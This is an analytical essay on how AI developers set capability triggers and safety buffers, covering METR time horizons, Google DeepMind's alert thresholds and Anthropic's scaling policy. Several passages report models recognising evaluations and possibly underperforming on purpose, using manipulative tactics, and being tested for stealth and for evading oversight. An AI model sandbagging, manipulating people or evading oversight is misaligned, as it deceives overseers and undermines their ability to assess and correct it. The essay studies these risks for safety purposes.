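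A one-off jump can use up a buffer even when the long-run trend is right. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a forecaster, reports that the longest measured horizon on METR's software tasks rose from about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. At a seven-month doubling time, that much progress would take almost nine months, so this release alone would have more than used up a six-month buffer based on the trend. The forecaster had guessed a month earlier that the record would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, and now thought this too low.

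Public models are also a poor guide to what a developer has in-house. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data, estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the estimate is right, a buffer that used to cover six months would now cover about three, with a range of roughly two to four and a half. Outsiders can't check the estimate closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

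Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling in length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This changes little for a 40-hour threshold, because every trigger in the table is well above 30 minutes. For a one-hour threshold, a trigger at 16% would be about ten minutes, and a small improvement could raise a model's time horizon from there to 30 minutes.

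### Measurement error

In the example, *M* was 1, which means the developer treated the score as exact. Real scores are much less precise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's range for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. With a 40-hour threshold, that range would fit both a model that hadn't reached the trigger and one that had already passed the threshold.

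Some of the error comes from the human task times. METR averages the times of the people who finished a task and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis without that assumption. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, which is reassuring for the part of the buffer that covers growth. The horizons themselves were less certain. They would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people who set the times were systematically faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individuals differ from each other. Counting the people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

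Setting *M* to 2.3 lowers the three triggers from 30%, 21% and 16% to 13%, 9% and 7%. This is a bigger change than switching from AISI's February rate to METR's November rate, which lowers the trigger by about a quarter. A developer with limited money might therefore get more from timing extra experts on long tasks than from refining its forecast. Part of any error in the human times cancels if the developer defines the threshold using the same tasks and people, since the error then moves the score and the threshold together.

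A model with a short average horizon may already be reliable at one long and dangerous task. METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A developer with a 40-hour threshold also has a practical reason to set a low trigger, because the tests may stop distinguishing between models well before 40 hours. AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the token limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added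 harder tasks, on which public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours.

AISI's token limit is another reason to think *E* = 2 may be too small. AISI uses the limit to keep results comparable over time, and accepts that the results understate what models can do. In its larger simulated attacks it allows up to 100 million tokens, forty times as many, and performance would probably still improve with more. A developer that uses a horizon from this kind of test needs to allow for what models could do with more tokens.

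### How often to test

The longer the gap between tests, the lower the trigger has to be. Assuming METR's 3.6-month doubling time, three months to prepare safeguards, and a further doubling from elicitation, the trigger could be as high as 23% of the danger threshold with monthly tests, 16% with quarterly tests, and 9% with tests every six months.

The three main developers at first specified how often they would test their models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, that December, called for tests after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the training that follows a model's main training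 run.

Developers later loosened or dropped these numbers. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but doubled the calendar interval to six months. OpenAI dropped its twofold rule when it rewrote its framework in April 2025, and Google promised in its February 2025 version to test "regularly" but gave no figure. A developer with no fixed interval can still test often, but outsiders can't work out whether its buffer is long enough.

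METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are still behind the leaders, recommends a similar pair of rules. Once a model passes the template's early thresholds, the developer runs a full assessment. The developer then repeats it for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, and at least every six months.

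Developers need both rules because models can improve with or without a large training run. A large run might finish a month after the last test, long before the next scheduled one. Better tools or fine-tuning can also improve a model between large runs, which METR gives as the reason for the six-month rule. AISI saw something similar with Mythos Preview, when a later version of the same model completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before.

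A compute interval is harder to turn into a buffer than a number of months, though, because the developer has to know how much a fourfold increase in compute raises the score. Under METR's template, the developer measures how performance on dangerous tasks has changed with compute before each large increase, and argues in writing that the next increase won't take the model past a threshold for which the developer lacks safeguards. A third party then has to approve the argument.

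### The chance of missing the warning

In the example so far, testers always notice when a model passes the trigger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of what happens when testers might miss it.

They place every AI system on a single scale of danger and suppose that testers have tests for different levels of it. No test can find a danger that isn't there, but any test may miss one that is. The testers' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected, so it can only be right or too low. If the detection rate *k* is the same all along the scale, the chance that a system at level *y* has slipped past a warning level *w* without any test noticing is:

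chance of no warning = e^(−k(y − w))

Bova and colleagues tried this on a scale from 0 to 10, with the danger threshold at 5 and danger rising by one level per time step. With good tests, which had a detection rate of 2, testers noticed the crossing half a step late on average. With a rate of 0.5, the average delay was 1.5 steps, and testers had just under a 10% chance of never noticing.

They then supposed that testers had run out of money for harder tests, so the rate fell to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of never noticing rose to 40% with the weaker tests and about 10% with the better ones. When they moved the threshold up into the poorly tested region, that chance rose above 80% for both.

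Suppose the developer wants a warning before systems reach level 5 and has only the weaker tests. By the same formula, with a trigger at level 3, there is a 37% chance that no warning comes in time. Lowering the trigger to level 1 reduces this to 14%, while keeping it at level 3 and switching to the better tests reduces it to 2%. A low trigger can make up for weak tests, but in this case better tests help more.

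Bova and colleagues also studied where to spend a limited testing budget. Testers who concentrate on dangers close to what current models can do will fall further behind as models improve. If they concentrate on the threshold instead, they may see no upward trend until a model reaches it, and the lack of a trend may encourage developers to speed up. The researchers recommend dividing the budget between the two and starting early, because a late start means spending more in less time for even a moderate chance of detection.

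All the numbers are illustrative, and the researchers say the detection rates of real tests would be hard to work out. A larger limitation is that their tests never give a false alarm, which leaves little reason to set the trigger above the bottom of the scale.

### Weighing false alarms against missed warnings

In practice false alarms are common, and they cost something. Suppose a model has just scored close to the trigger, and the developer can either start on the safeguards now or wait for the next test. Let *p* be the chance that, if it waits, the model or its successor will reach the threshold before the safeguards are ready. Let *F* be the cost of acting needlessly, and *H* the harm that acting now would have prevented. Acting is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × F, or:

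p > F / (F + H)

If a missed warning is as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when *p* is above 50%. If a missed warning is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 9%, and if it is fifty times as bad, to 2%.

Under this rule, the 21% trigger in the earlier example is right only if a missed warning and a false alarm are equally bad. That trigger used best guesses for everything and left no margin for error, so a model that scores exactly 21% has about an even chance of reaching the threshold within six months. Suppose the developer thinks its estimate of the buffer could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). If a missed warning is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the trigger moves down to 8% of the threshold. If it is fifty times as bad, the trigger moves down to 5%, or about two hours for a 40-hour threshold.

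Nobody knows the values of *F* and *H*, and people who disagree about triggers often disagree about these values. Writing down the values they assume at least separates that disagreement from the one about how capable the model is. *H* includes only the harm that safeguards would prevent, so a developer with weak safeguards has less reason to act early than one with good safeguards. *F* depends on what the developer chooses to do when the trigger is reached.

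### The case for a low trigger, and the case against

Most of the considerations so far favour a low trigger. The harms could be very large, test scores tend to understate ability, and forecasters have repeatedly had to raise their estimates of the pace of progress. Low triggers also fall in the range where testers have the most tasks and the most human completion times for comparison.

The first argument against a low trigger is that it can restrict useful models. A model that can find flaws in software helps the people who fix them, and AISI notes that defenders have made significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. If a developer holds such a model back because of a false alarm, some of those flaws stay unfixed, so *F* includes some security risk as well as lost revenue.

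Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do outside the test. The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that projections from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives this some support. It estimates how often coding agents finish the company's own research tasks unaided. In October the rate was 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. One would expect a model with a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks to do far better. METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check.

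This is a good reason to doubt the level of the scores, but a weaker reason to doubt their growth. In March, OpenAI's agents finished only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they did better than that on tasks twice as long, so the task length they could manage at that success rate had more than doubled in seven months. But according to the essay, progress inside OpenAI at 80% reliability was much slower from June to October than METR's trend would predict. It is also unclear how far this applies to hacking, where the attacker can choose the target and try again after a failure.

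The hardest objection to answer is that people learn to ignore alarms. If a missed warning is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, then under the rule the developer should act on a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, and 49 out of 50 models that score exactly at the trigger would be false alarms. Each decision to act may be correct, but a team that has delayed several launches over false alarms will find it harder to delay the next one. Bova and colleagues also warn that developers facing a deadline will dismiss early warnings as false positives and then work on justifying the dismissal. A very low trigger makes the dismissal more believable, because the warnings usually are false positives.

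A low trigger also stops being useful once every new model passes it. Public models passed the 6.3-hour mark on METR's software tasks in early 2026. A developer whose only trigger was set there would now get an alarm for every leading model, and could not tell from the alarm which ones were close to 40 hours.

### Using more than one trigger

Much of the conflict goes away if the first trigger only leads to extra testing. Two weeks of testing does far less harm than a missed warning, so the decision rule allows the developer to start it even when the chance of danger is very small. More disruptive steps, such as restricting who can use the model, can wait for a higher trigger and better evidence.

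Under METR's template, the developer first runs inexpensive benchmarks on its models and sets "pre-hazard thresholds" well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. For one multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols, the template lists reference scores of 79% for human experts and 57.4% for GPT-4o, and leaves the developer to choose a threshold below both. A model that reaches any of these thresholds goes on to the full assessment. The developer also publishes two sets of scores above the pre-hazard thresholds. The lower set marks the point below which it is confident that a model isn't dangerous, and the higher set is its best estimate of how a dangerous model would score. The gap between the two sets is a safety buffer that outsiders can compare with the pace of progress.

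*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes an even earlier stage. Some developers run light, automated tests during training and watch for "leading indicators", results that depart from the pattern of earlier models. A sharp jump in a risky area or an unexpectedly low score may call for immediate investigation, since a low score could mean that the test is broken or that the model is underperforming on purpose. Some developers had also begun to experiment with partial credit and component skills. The Forum cautions that nobody can yet reliably predict what a given benchmark gain will mean in the real world.

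The Forum estimates that automated comparisons with earlier models take days, and that closer study of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 10% during two weeks of testing, which is a small part of the buffer. Preparing the safeguards usually takes much longer, so a developer that begins some of that work at the first trigger can set the second one higher.

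## How has Google DeepMind used its alert thresholds?

Google DeepMind already uses a two-stage system of this kind. Short tests trigger an alert, and closer study determines whether the model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), the company's term for a capability threshold. Its models have triggered alerts in two areas. In cybersecurity, successive models triggered the alert, but Google judged each to be below the CCL. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Google revised its framework soon after the first alert, and its next flagship model was below the new alert threshold.

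### How an alert works

Google has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. Version 1 had CCLs for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents. By version 3 the list had changed to CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research, with an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

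Under version 3.1, Google runs its early warning evaluations before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company. Testers build the evaluations around specific attack scenarios and try to give the model the tools and computing power a real system would have. They then compare the results with the alert threshold.

Google repeats the full assessment for a later version of a model only if that version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine Google's reasons for calling the risk acceptable. It can also skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers.

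When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google works out how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level (CCL), with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist of safeguards against model theft and misuse. An alert doesn't block a release, because Google treats any model below its CCLs as an acceptable risk.

As part of the response plan, Google may also raise the alert threshold if it judges that the risks remain acceptable and that the model is still "distant" from the CCL. It can lower the threshold if progress speeds up and the buffer looks too small. Some flexibility is necessary, but the framework doesn't define "distant" numerically, and Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. A developer under pressure to launch could raise the threshold each time a model crossed it. Trust in the clause should therefore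 depend on the evidence Google gives, when it raises the threshold, that the model is still distant from the CCL.

### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover risks that Google calls "significant" and that may appear before the "severe" risks covered by a CCL. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, describes this as one of two main changes. The other is a higher security standard for misuse risks, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups.

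TCLs and alert thresholds both sit below CCLs, but an alert means that a model may soon be dangerous, while a TCL is a level at which Google thinks a model could already do significant harm. Reaching a TCL therefore calls for safeguards and a decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At a CCL, Google also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough.

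Google has set TCLs for CBRN and for machine-learning research and misalignment, but not for cyber, so the alert threshold is the only formal step below the cyber CCL. This gap is odd because Google's models have been over the alert threshold longest in cyber.

### What the cyber tests measure

A model reaches the first cyber CCL, Cyber Uplift Level 1, if it helps attackers enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The model doesn't have to carry out an attack alone.

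To decide what counts as enough, Google studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, data theft, state espionage and computer worms. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the method, which Rodriguez and colleagues had set out in a paper earlier that year. The team split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions on the target. One or two experts per case then estimated what each phase had cost, and the team estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

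A model can make an attack cheaper even if it can't break into anything by itself. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, and 60% of that is spent on reconnaissance and building tools. A model that can do 80% of this work cuts the cost of the attack to $520,000.

The same research produced a benchmark of "key skills" covering reconnaissance, tool development, tool use and operational security (staying hidden during and after an attack). The first version has 50 challenges, 12 of them rated hard, meaning suited to an experienced professional. Each challenge is a component task that isolates a bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability.

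The agent can run commands and Python scripts and search the web. It gets between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counts as solving the challenge if any attempt succeeds. This score is therefore a poor measure of reliability. A model that succeeds on average once in 50 attempts would almost certainly get credit if it had 200.

### From 6 of 12 to 11 of 12

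In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro became the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, also reached it. Google concluded that neither model had reached the CCL. It reports that the 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges.

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 tasks. On two of them, it found a shortcut that the designers hadn't intended. Google's experts read the records of those runs and counted both as passes, because they concluded that the shortcuts made the tasks only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way.

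Google was right to count the two cases solved by a shortcut in a test of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker could use a shortcut too. It also disclosed both cases, so readers can subtract them. The score is then 9 of 12, which is still 50% higher than the 2.5 models' score.

The alert threshold is harder to locate. Google wrote that completing almost all the hard challenges brought Gemini 3 Pro "over the alert threshold", which suggests a threshold somewhere above 6 challenges. But the 2.5 models had already reached an alert threshold by solving about half the challenges. Google had updated its framework in between, and it described the alert as one that "continues to be met". It didn't publish the score required at either date, so outsiders can't tell whether the threshold had changed.

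### Do 13 failed attacks cancel the alarm?

Google had expected its component tasks to become too easy, and had worked with an outside company on a second set, made up of 13 challenges that simulate whole attacks. In one pattern, the agent surveys the target, exploits a vulnerability, maps the network behind it and then exploits a second vulnerability. Together, the challenges cover all seven types of attack that Rodriguez and colleagues had identified.

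Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13. Google cited this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was below the CCL, after the model's results on component tasks had triggered the alert.

Following a cheap test with a harder, more realistic one makes good sense. Google planned the harder set because it expected the old one to become too easy, so the new set doesn't look like an excuse found after an awkward score. The gap between 11 of 12 on the old set and 0 of 13 on the new one shows that the model was failing at something about joining the steps together.

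The CCL is about uplift, but full success measures autonomy. Google describes "full or partial automation" of the key skills as the way AI lowers the cost of an attack. If a model solves nearly every bottleneck task, a human attacker can link the steps together. In the $1 million example, the model would score 0 of 13 but still remove almost half the cost. To dismiss the alert by the CCL's standard, Google would need to estimate how much Gemini 3 Pro reduces the cost of an attack. Its cost study is meant to support such estimates, but the report gives none for this model.

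The zero is also weaker statistical evidence than it looks. A model with a 30% chance of completing any one stage per try would succeed at least once in ten tries at a component task 97% of the time, so it would pass nearly everything in the first set. If the same model made ten attempts at each of 13 four-stage attacks, starting fresh every time, it would have a 0.8% chance (0.3⁴) of completing an attack on each attempt and about a 35% chance of failing all 130 attempts. An attacker who could keep the progress from each stage would need only about 13 tries at individual stages, on average, to finish one of these attacks.

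With 200 attempts per attack instead of ten, the same model would be practically certain to succeed on at least one challenge, so a score of zero would be much stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability. Google reports only that the number of attempts ranged from 10 to 200. Even with unlimited attempts, 13 challenges is a small sample. If they were drawn at random from all attacks of this kind, a model that could complete up to about a fifth of such attacks could still plausibly score zero out of 13.

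The number of stages Gemini 3 Pro completed in each attack would have been the most useful information, but Google gave only the pass-or-fail result. The company said it hoped to publish more detail later.

Google had some other evidence. Its cybersecurity experts made the final decision after reviewing the results, and outside testers found that the model was faster than people at certain tasks, such as basic reverse engineering, but still struggled with hard ones. Google's conclusion was probably right about autonomous attacks in November 2025. Its conclusion about uplift rested mostly on expert judgement, and the number reported with it does not measure uplift.

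After Gemini 3 Pro, only one hard component task was left unsolved, so the old benchmark could hardly measure further progress. By dismissing the alarm in this way, Google DeepMind had also made the set of 13 attacks its working test, but the report sets no alert threshold for it. A new threshold at, say, two completed attacks or a set number of stages would have restored the buffer.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro, Argon and Carbon

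Google did extra cyber testing on the next model in the series, Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold. Google's model card, in a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' published documents, reports that the new model was more capable. It was again over the alert threshold, but Google judged that it fell short of the uplift that the CCL requires. The earlier alert led Google to look more closely at the next model, which is a modest point in the system's favour.

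Google said Gemini 4 Argon could find, confirm and patch critical software flaws without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (1 October 2026). One flaw it found exposed patients' personal information in software used by hospitals worldwide, and earlier frontier models had missed it. Google first gave a version without cyber guardrails to a selected group of cyber defenders, and said it was strengthening its safeguards before a wider release.

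The executive summary of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by the newsletter thezvi, states that "we cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". It names three: Cyber Uplift Level 1, the equivalent CCL for biological information, and a TCL for stealth and situational awareness.

The word "approaching" makes this hard to interpret. It is weaker than "cannot rule out being at the CCL", the formal status that Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro report had defined for doubtful cases. Taken literally, it means that Argon might be getting close to the CCL, which Google had been reporting about its models in cyber since Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the same summary describes a significant step up in capability and new safeguards in response, and it would be strange to present an alert more than a year old as news. thezvi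 took the passage to mean that Argon had potentially crossed key thresholds, but called the layout of the report's threshold table sloppy and confusing.

The more natural reading is that Google could no longer show that Argon was below the cyber CCL. But a company that has defined status terms should use them, because an early-warning system is supposed to establish whether a model is "approaching" a threshold or "at" it.

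Argon's failures on tests were also harder to trust. thezvi reports that Argon recognised evaluations much more often than earlier models did, and that the evidence is mixed on whether this affected the results. Google's report has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its CBRN tests. If a model may be underperforming deliberately, its failure to complete an attack is a weaker reason to dismiss an alert, but a success is still as strong evidence of capability as before.

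Google followed Argon within weeks with Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for software engineering and security work. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that, with guardrails off, the model scored 88.2% on a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software and 54.8% on ExploitGym, a test of whether vulnerabilities can be exploited. Google again gave cyber defenders access first. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) announced the general release on 10 November, 12 days after the Help Net Security article.

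Help Net Security's account doesn't give Carbon's CCL status. Version 3.1 calls for a full assessment before general release if Google regards Carbon as a new frontier model. If Google regards it as a later version of Argon, Carbon needs a new assessment only when its added capability could undermine the case Google made for Argon. None of the benchmarks measures uplift to attackers, so Carbon's position relative to the cyber CCL remains unknown.

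### The biological alert that went away

The CBRN case began a few months after the cyber one. The AI Agent Index, a database of agent systems hosted at MIT, records that Google judged Gemini 2.5 Pro to be below the CBRN threshold because no Gemini model consistently or completely got a user through the key bottleneck stages.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think followed, with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*|model card dated 1 August 2025.

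It was the first model to reach the CBRN alert threshold, and Google could not initially rule out that it had also reached the CCL. After further analysis, Google was satisfied that it had not. The model was a variant of one that Google had cleared that spring, and the alert came at the same time as the doubt about the CCL, so the safety buffer gave Google no lead time.

Google published version 3.0 of the framework on 22 September, seven weeks after the Deep Think card. The older CBRN threshold, as the AI Agent Index quotes it, covered a model that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increase the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one covers a model that, in a set of reference scenarios, gives low- to medium-resourced actors uplift that results in additional expected harm on a severe scale.

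In November, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CBRN alert threshold under the updated framework. Deep Think had reached the threshold earlier. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, with a notable gain on questions about cloning. It showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting virology protocols. Since Gemini 3 Pro did at least as well on these proxy tests, the change in status was probably due more to the new framework than to any difference between the models.

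Google DeepMind said it changed its method because the old one focused on a model's capability in isolation. The new one tries to assess how much additional harm that capability would cause in the real world. This is a reasonable aim, because a multiple-choice score shows little about laboratory work.

The other evidence on Gemini 3 Pro mostly fits. Experts who tried to get help from it stage by stage found minimal uplift over the web, mainly in time saved. Its answers to open-ended questions were accurate but lacked the detail that a poorly resourced attacker would need. Outside testers found that it saved trained users time, but gave less trained users little help and sometimes hindered them. Another outside group tested radiological and nuclear risks and rated the model's potential for misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four grades.

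However, Google replaced something it could measure fairly well with expected harm, which it can barely measure. Its report calls estimates of harm in these scenarios "highly uncertain" for lack of historical and experimental data. An early warning should come before that uncertainty is resolved, so if testers need good evidence of expected harm to raise an alert, the alert will tend to come late.

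The timing is also suspicious, because Google changed the standard after a model had set off the alert and before the next flagship model was reported against it. The change may still have been right, since a first alert is a natural time to find faults in a threshold. But with little extra work, Google could have scored Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro under both the old and new standards. Readers could then have seen how much of the change in results came from the model and how much from the new standard.

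Writing about Argon, thezvi makes a broader criticism. Developers increasingly run a range of tests and then make an overall judgment. The newsletter argues that this works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one that treats the process as a formality. It considers the three leading developers' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything.

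Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, so switching off the alert had limited practical effect. Eleven months later, Google named the biological CCL again in its statement on Argon. The recalibrated standard had therefore not made the threshold unreachable, and Deep Think's alert looks less like a false alarm than it did in November 2025.

### Research, manipulation and stealth

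In other areas, Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the alert thresholds. For machine-learning research, Google gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of engineering problems that take people several hours each, and it scored substantially below the threshold. RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of a researcher's job, which makes it a sensible first screen. A low score is good evidence that a model can't do the whole job, though a high score would be much weaker evidence that it can.

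For automated AI research, Google may also use information about its own progress. In cyber or biology, an attacker might work harder than Google's testers to bring out a dangerous ability, but Google doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort than it does into automating AI research. If its own engineers can't use a model to speed up that research, probably nobody else can with the same model. Google DeepMind took this approach with Argon and found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some components of the work were becoming automated. This resembles the cyber results of a year earlier, when progress also appeared first in parts of the work.

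Google DeepMind tested for harmful manipulation in a study of 610 people. Some talked with a chatbot and others read flashcards, and researchers measured changes in their opinions and in their willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly better at changing minds, and the results were not near the alert thresholds. If Google had based its thresholds on how often the model tried to manipulate people, it would have recorded an increase without a significant increase in effect.

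The third level Google named for Argon, stealth and situational awareness, concerns a model's ability to understand its own circumstances and avoid oversight. In one test, the agent has to notice that a setting is cutting its answers short and change the setting. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Google made this area a TCL in April 2026, and by October the company could not rule out that Argon was approaching that level. Google defines alert thresholds only for CCLs, so there could have been no formal alert before then.

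### How many months of notice?

The dates below are based on reading the Argon statement as the point when Google could no longer show that a model was below the level in question. If "approaching" was meant literally, the periods in the first and third rows have not ended yet.

| Area | First alert | Later finding | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Argon, October 2026 | About 17 months |
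| CBRN, by Google's first view of Deep Think | Deep Think, August 2025 | The same model | None |
| CBRN, by Google's later view of Deep Think | Deep Think, August 2025 | Argon, October 2026 | About 14 months, with the alert off in November 2025 |
| Stealth and situational awareness | No alert threshold | Argon, October 2026 | None |

The seventeen-month cyber figure is measured from May 2025, when Google last updated the model card for *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*. A trigger set "marginally earlier" than the CCL should give far less warning than that. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for cyber tasks, models would improve about twelvefold in seventeen months.

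One explanation is that Google set the first trigger very low. Another is that the CCL became harder to reach in September 2025, when Google began to judge models by expected harm in cyber as well as in CBRN. In that case, the change in standard accounts for some of the 17 months. Google's published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

The jump to 11 of 12 in November 2025 was probably the more useful cyber warning. It came about 11 months before the Argon statement and showed that the model had nearly all the component skills and that full attacks were the only remaining obstacle.

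## How have Anthropic's warning levels worked?

Google did not publish the score its models needed to trigger the cyber alert, but the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, specified a numerical safety buffer. Thirteen months later, Anthropic withdrew the number because its tests couldn't measure the buffer. Later versions rely much more on judgement, and in November 2026 Anthropic declared one of its thresholds met based on a forecast.

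### A buffer with a number

Anthropic's 2023 policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company's models were then at ASL-2, and the next level, ASL-3, meant higher risk and stricter safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

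To keep that promise, Anthropic had to know in advance that a model was getting close to dangerous capabilities. It promised to define "warning sign evaluations" for each new level. The evaluations were meant to leave a buffer, so that a model they cleared would need about six times as much effective compute before it could become dangerous.

This fitted the schedule of testing after every fourfold increase. A model just outside the buffer at one test could grow fourfold before the next test and still need to grow another 1.5-fold to reach the danger level.

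How long a sixfold buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses ninefold growth in effective compute per year as an illustrative pace. The buffer would last about ten months at that pace. At twice that pace, which Anthropic defines as 81-fold growth per year, it would last about five months.

### What Anthropic dropped

In October 2024, after testing Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet under this policy, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy. The review, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, lists several lapses. The latest round of tests had finished three days late, a minor delay. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating the models' capabilities was low.

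More importantly, Anthropic admitted that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques couldn't produce confident ones. Outsiders who read the policy that year would have believed that the buffer had been measured in every domain. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

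Anthropic then rewrote the policy, and it has rewritten it again since.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | In force since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety buffer | Six times effective compute | Informal estimates of how capabilities will grow | No figure |
| Evidence | Tests named in advance | A case that the model is far enough from the threshold | A reasoned assessment of risk |
| Timing | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months | Every fourfold increase, or six months | A risk report every three to six months |
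| Autonomous replication | A threshold for stricter safeguards | A checkpoint for further testing | No separate checkpoint |

Anthropic also dropped its rule that it would use 1% of compute for elicitation. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

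Anthropic's reasons for dropping the named tests are partly convincing. Fixed tests can miss new risks or set off alarms when a model is still far from dangerous, and Anthropic's best tests were changing too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Dropping the sixfold buffer is harder to justify. If the science couldn't support that figure, it couldn't support confidence that a smaller margin was safe either. Anthropic could have responded by testing more often or lowering the trigger, but it tested less often, saying that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to run frequent tests rather than thorough ones.

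One change in 2024 made the policy stricter by requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Weak evidence therefore counted against releasing the model under the existing safeguards.

### The checkpoint for autonomous work

In 2023, Anthropic would have required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could replicate and adapt autonomously, an ability ARC Evals had studied that year. Anthropic listed placeholder tasks and used a rough standard of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. By October 2024, it had concluded that a model with this level of ability would not need ASL-3 safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards.

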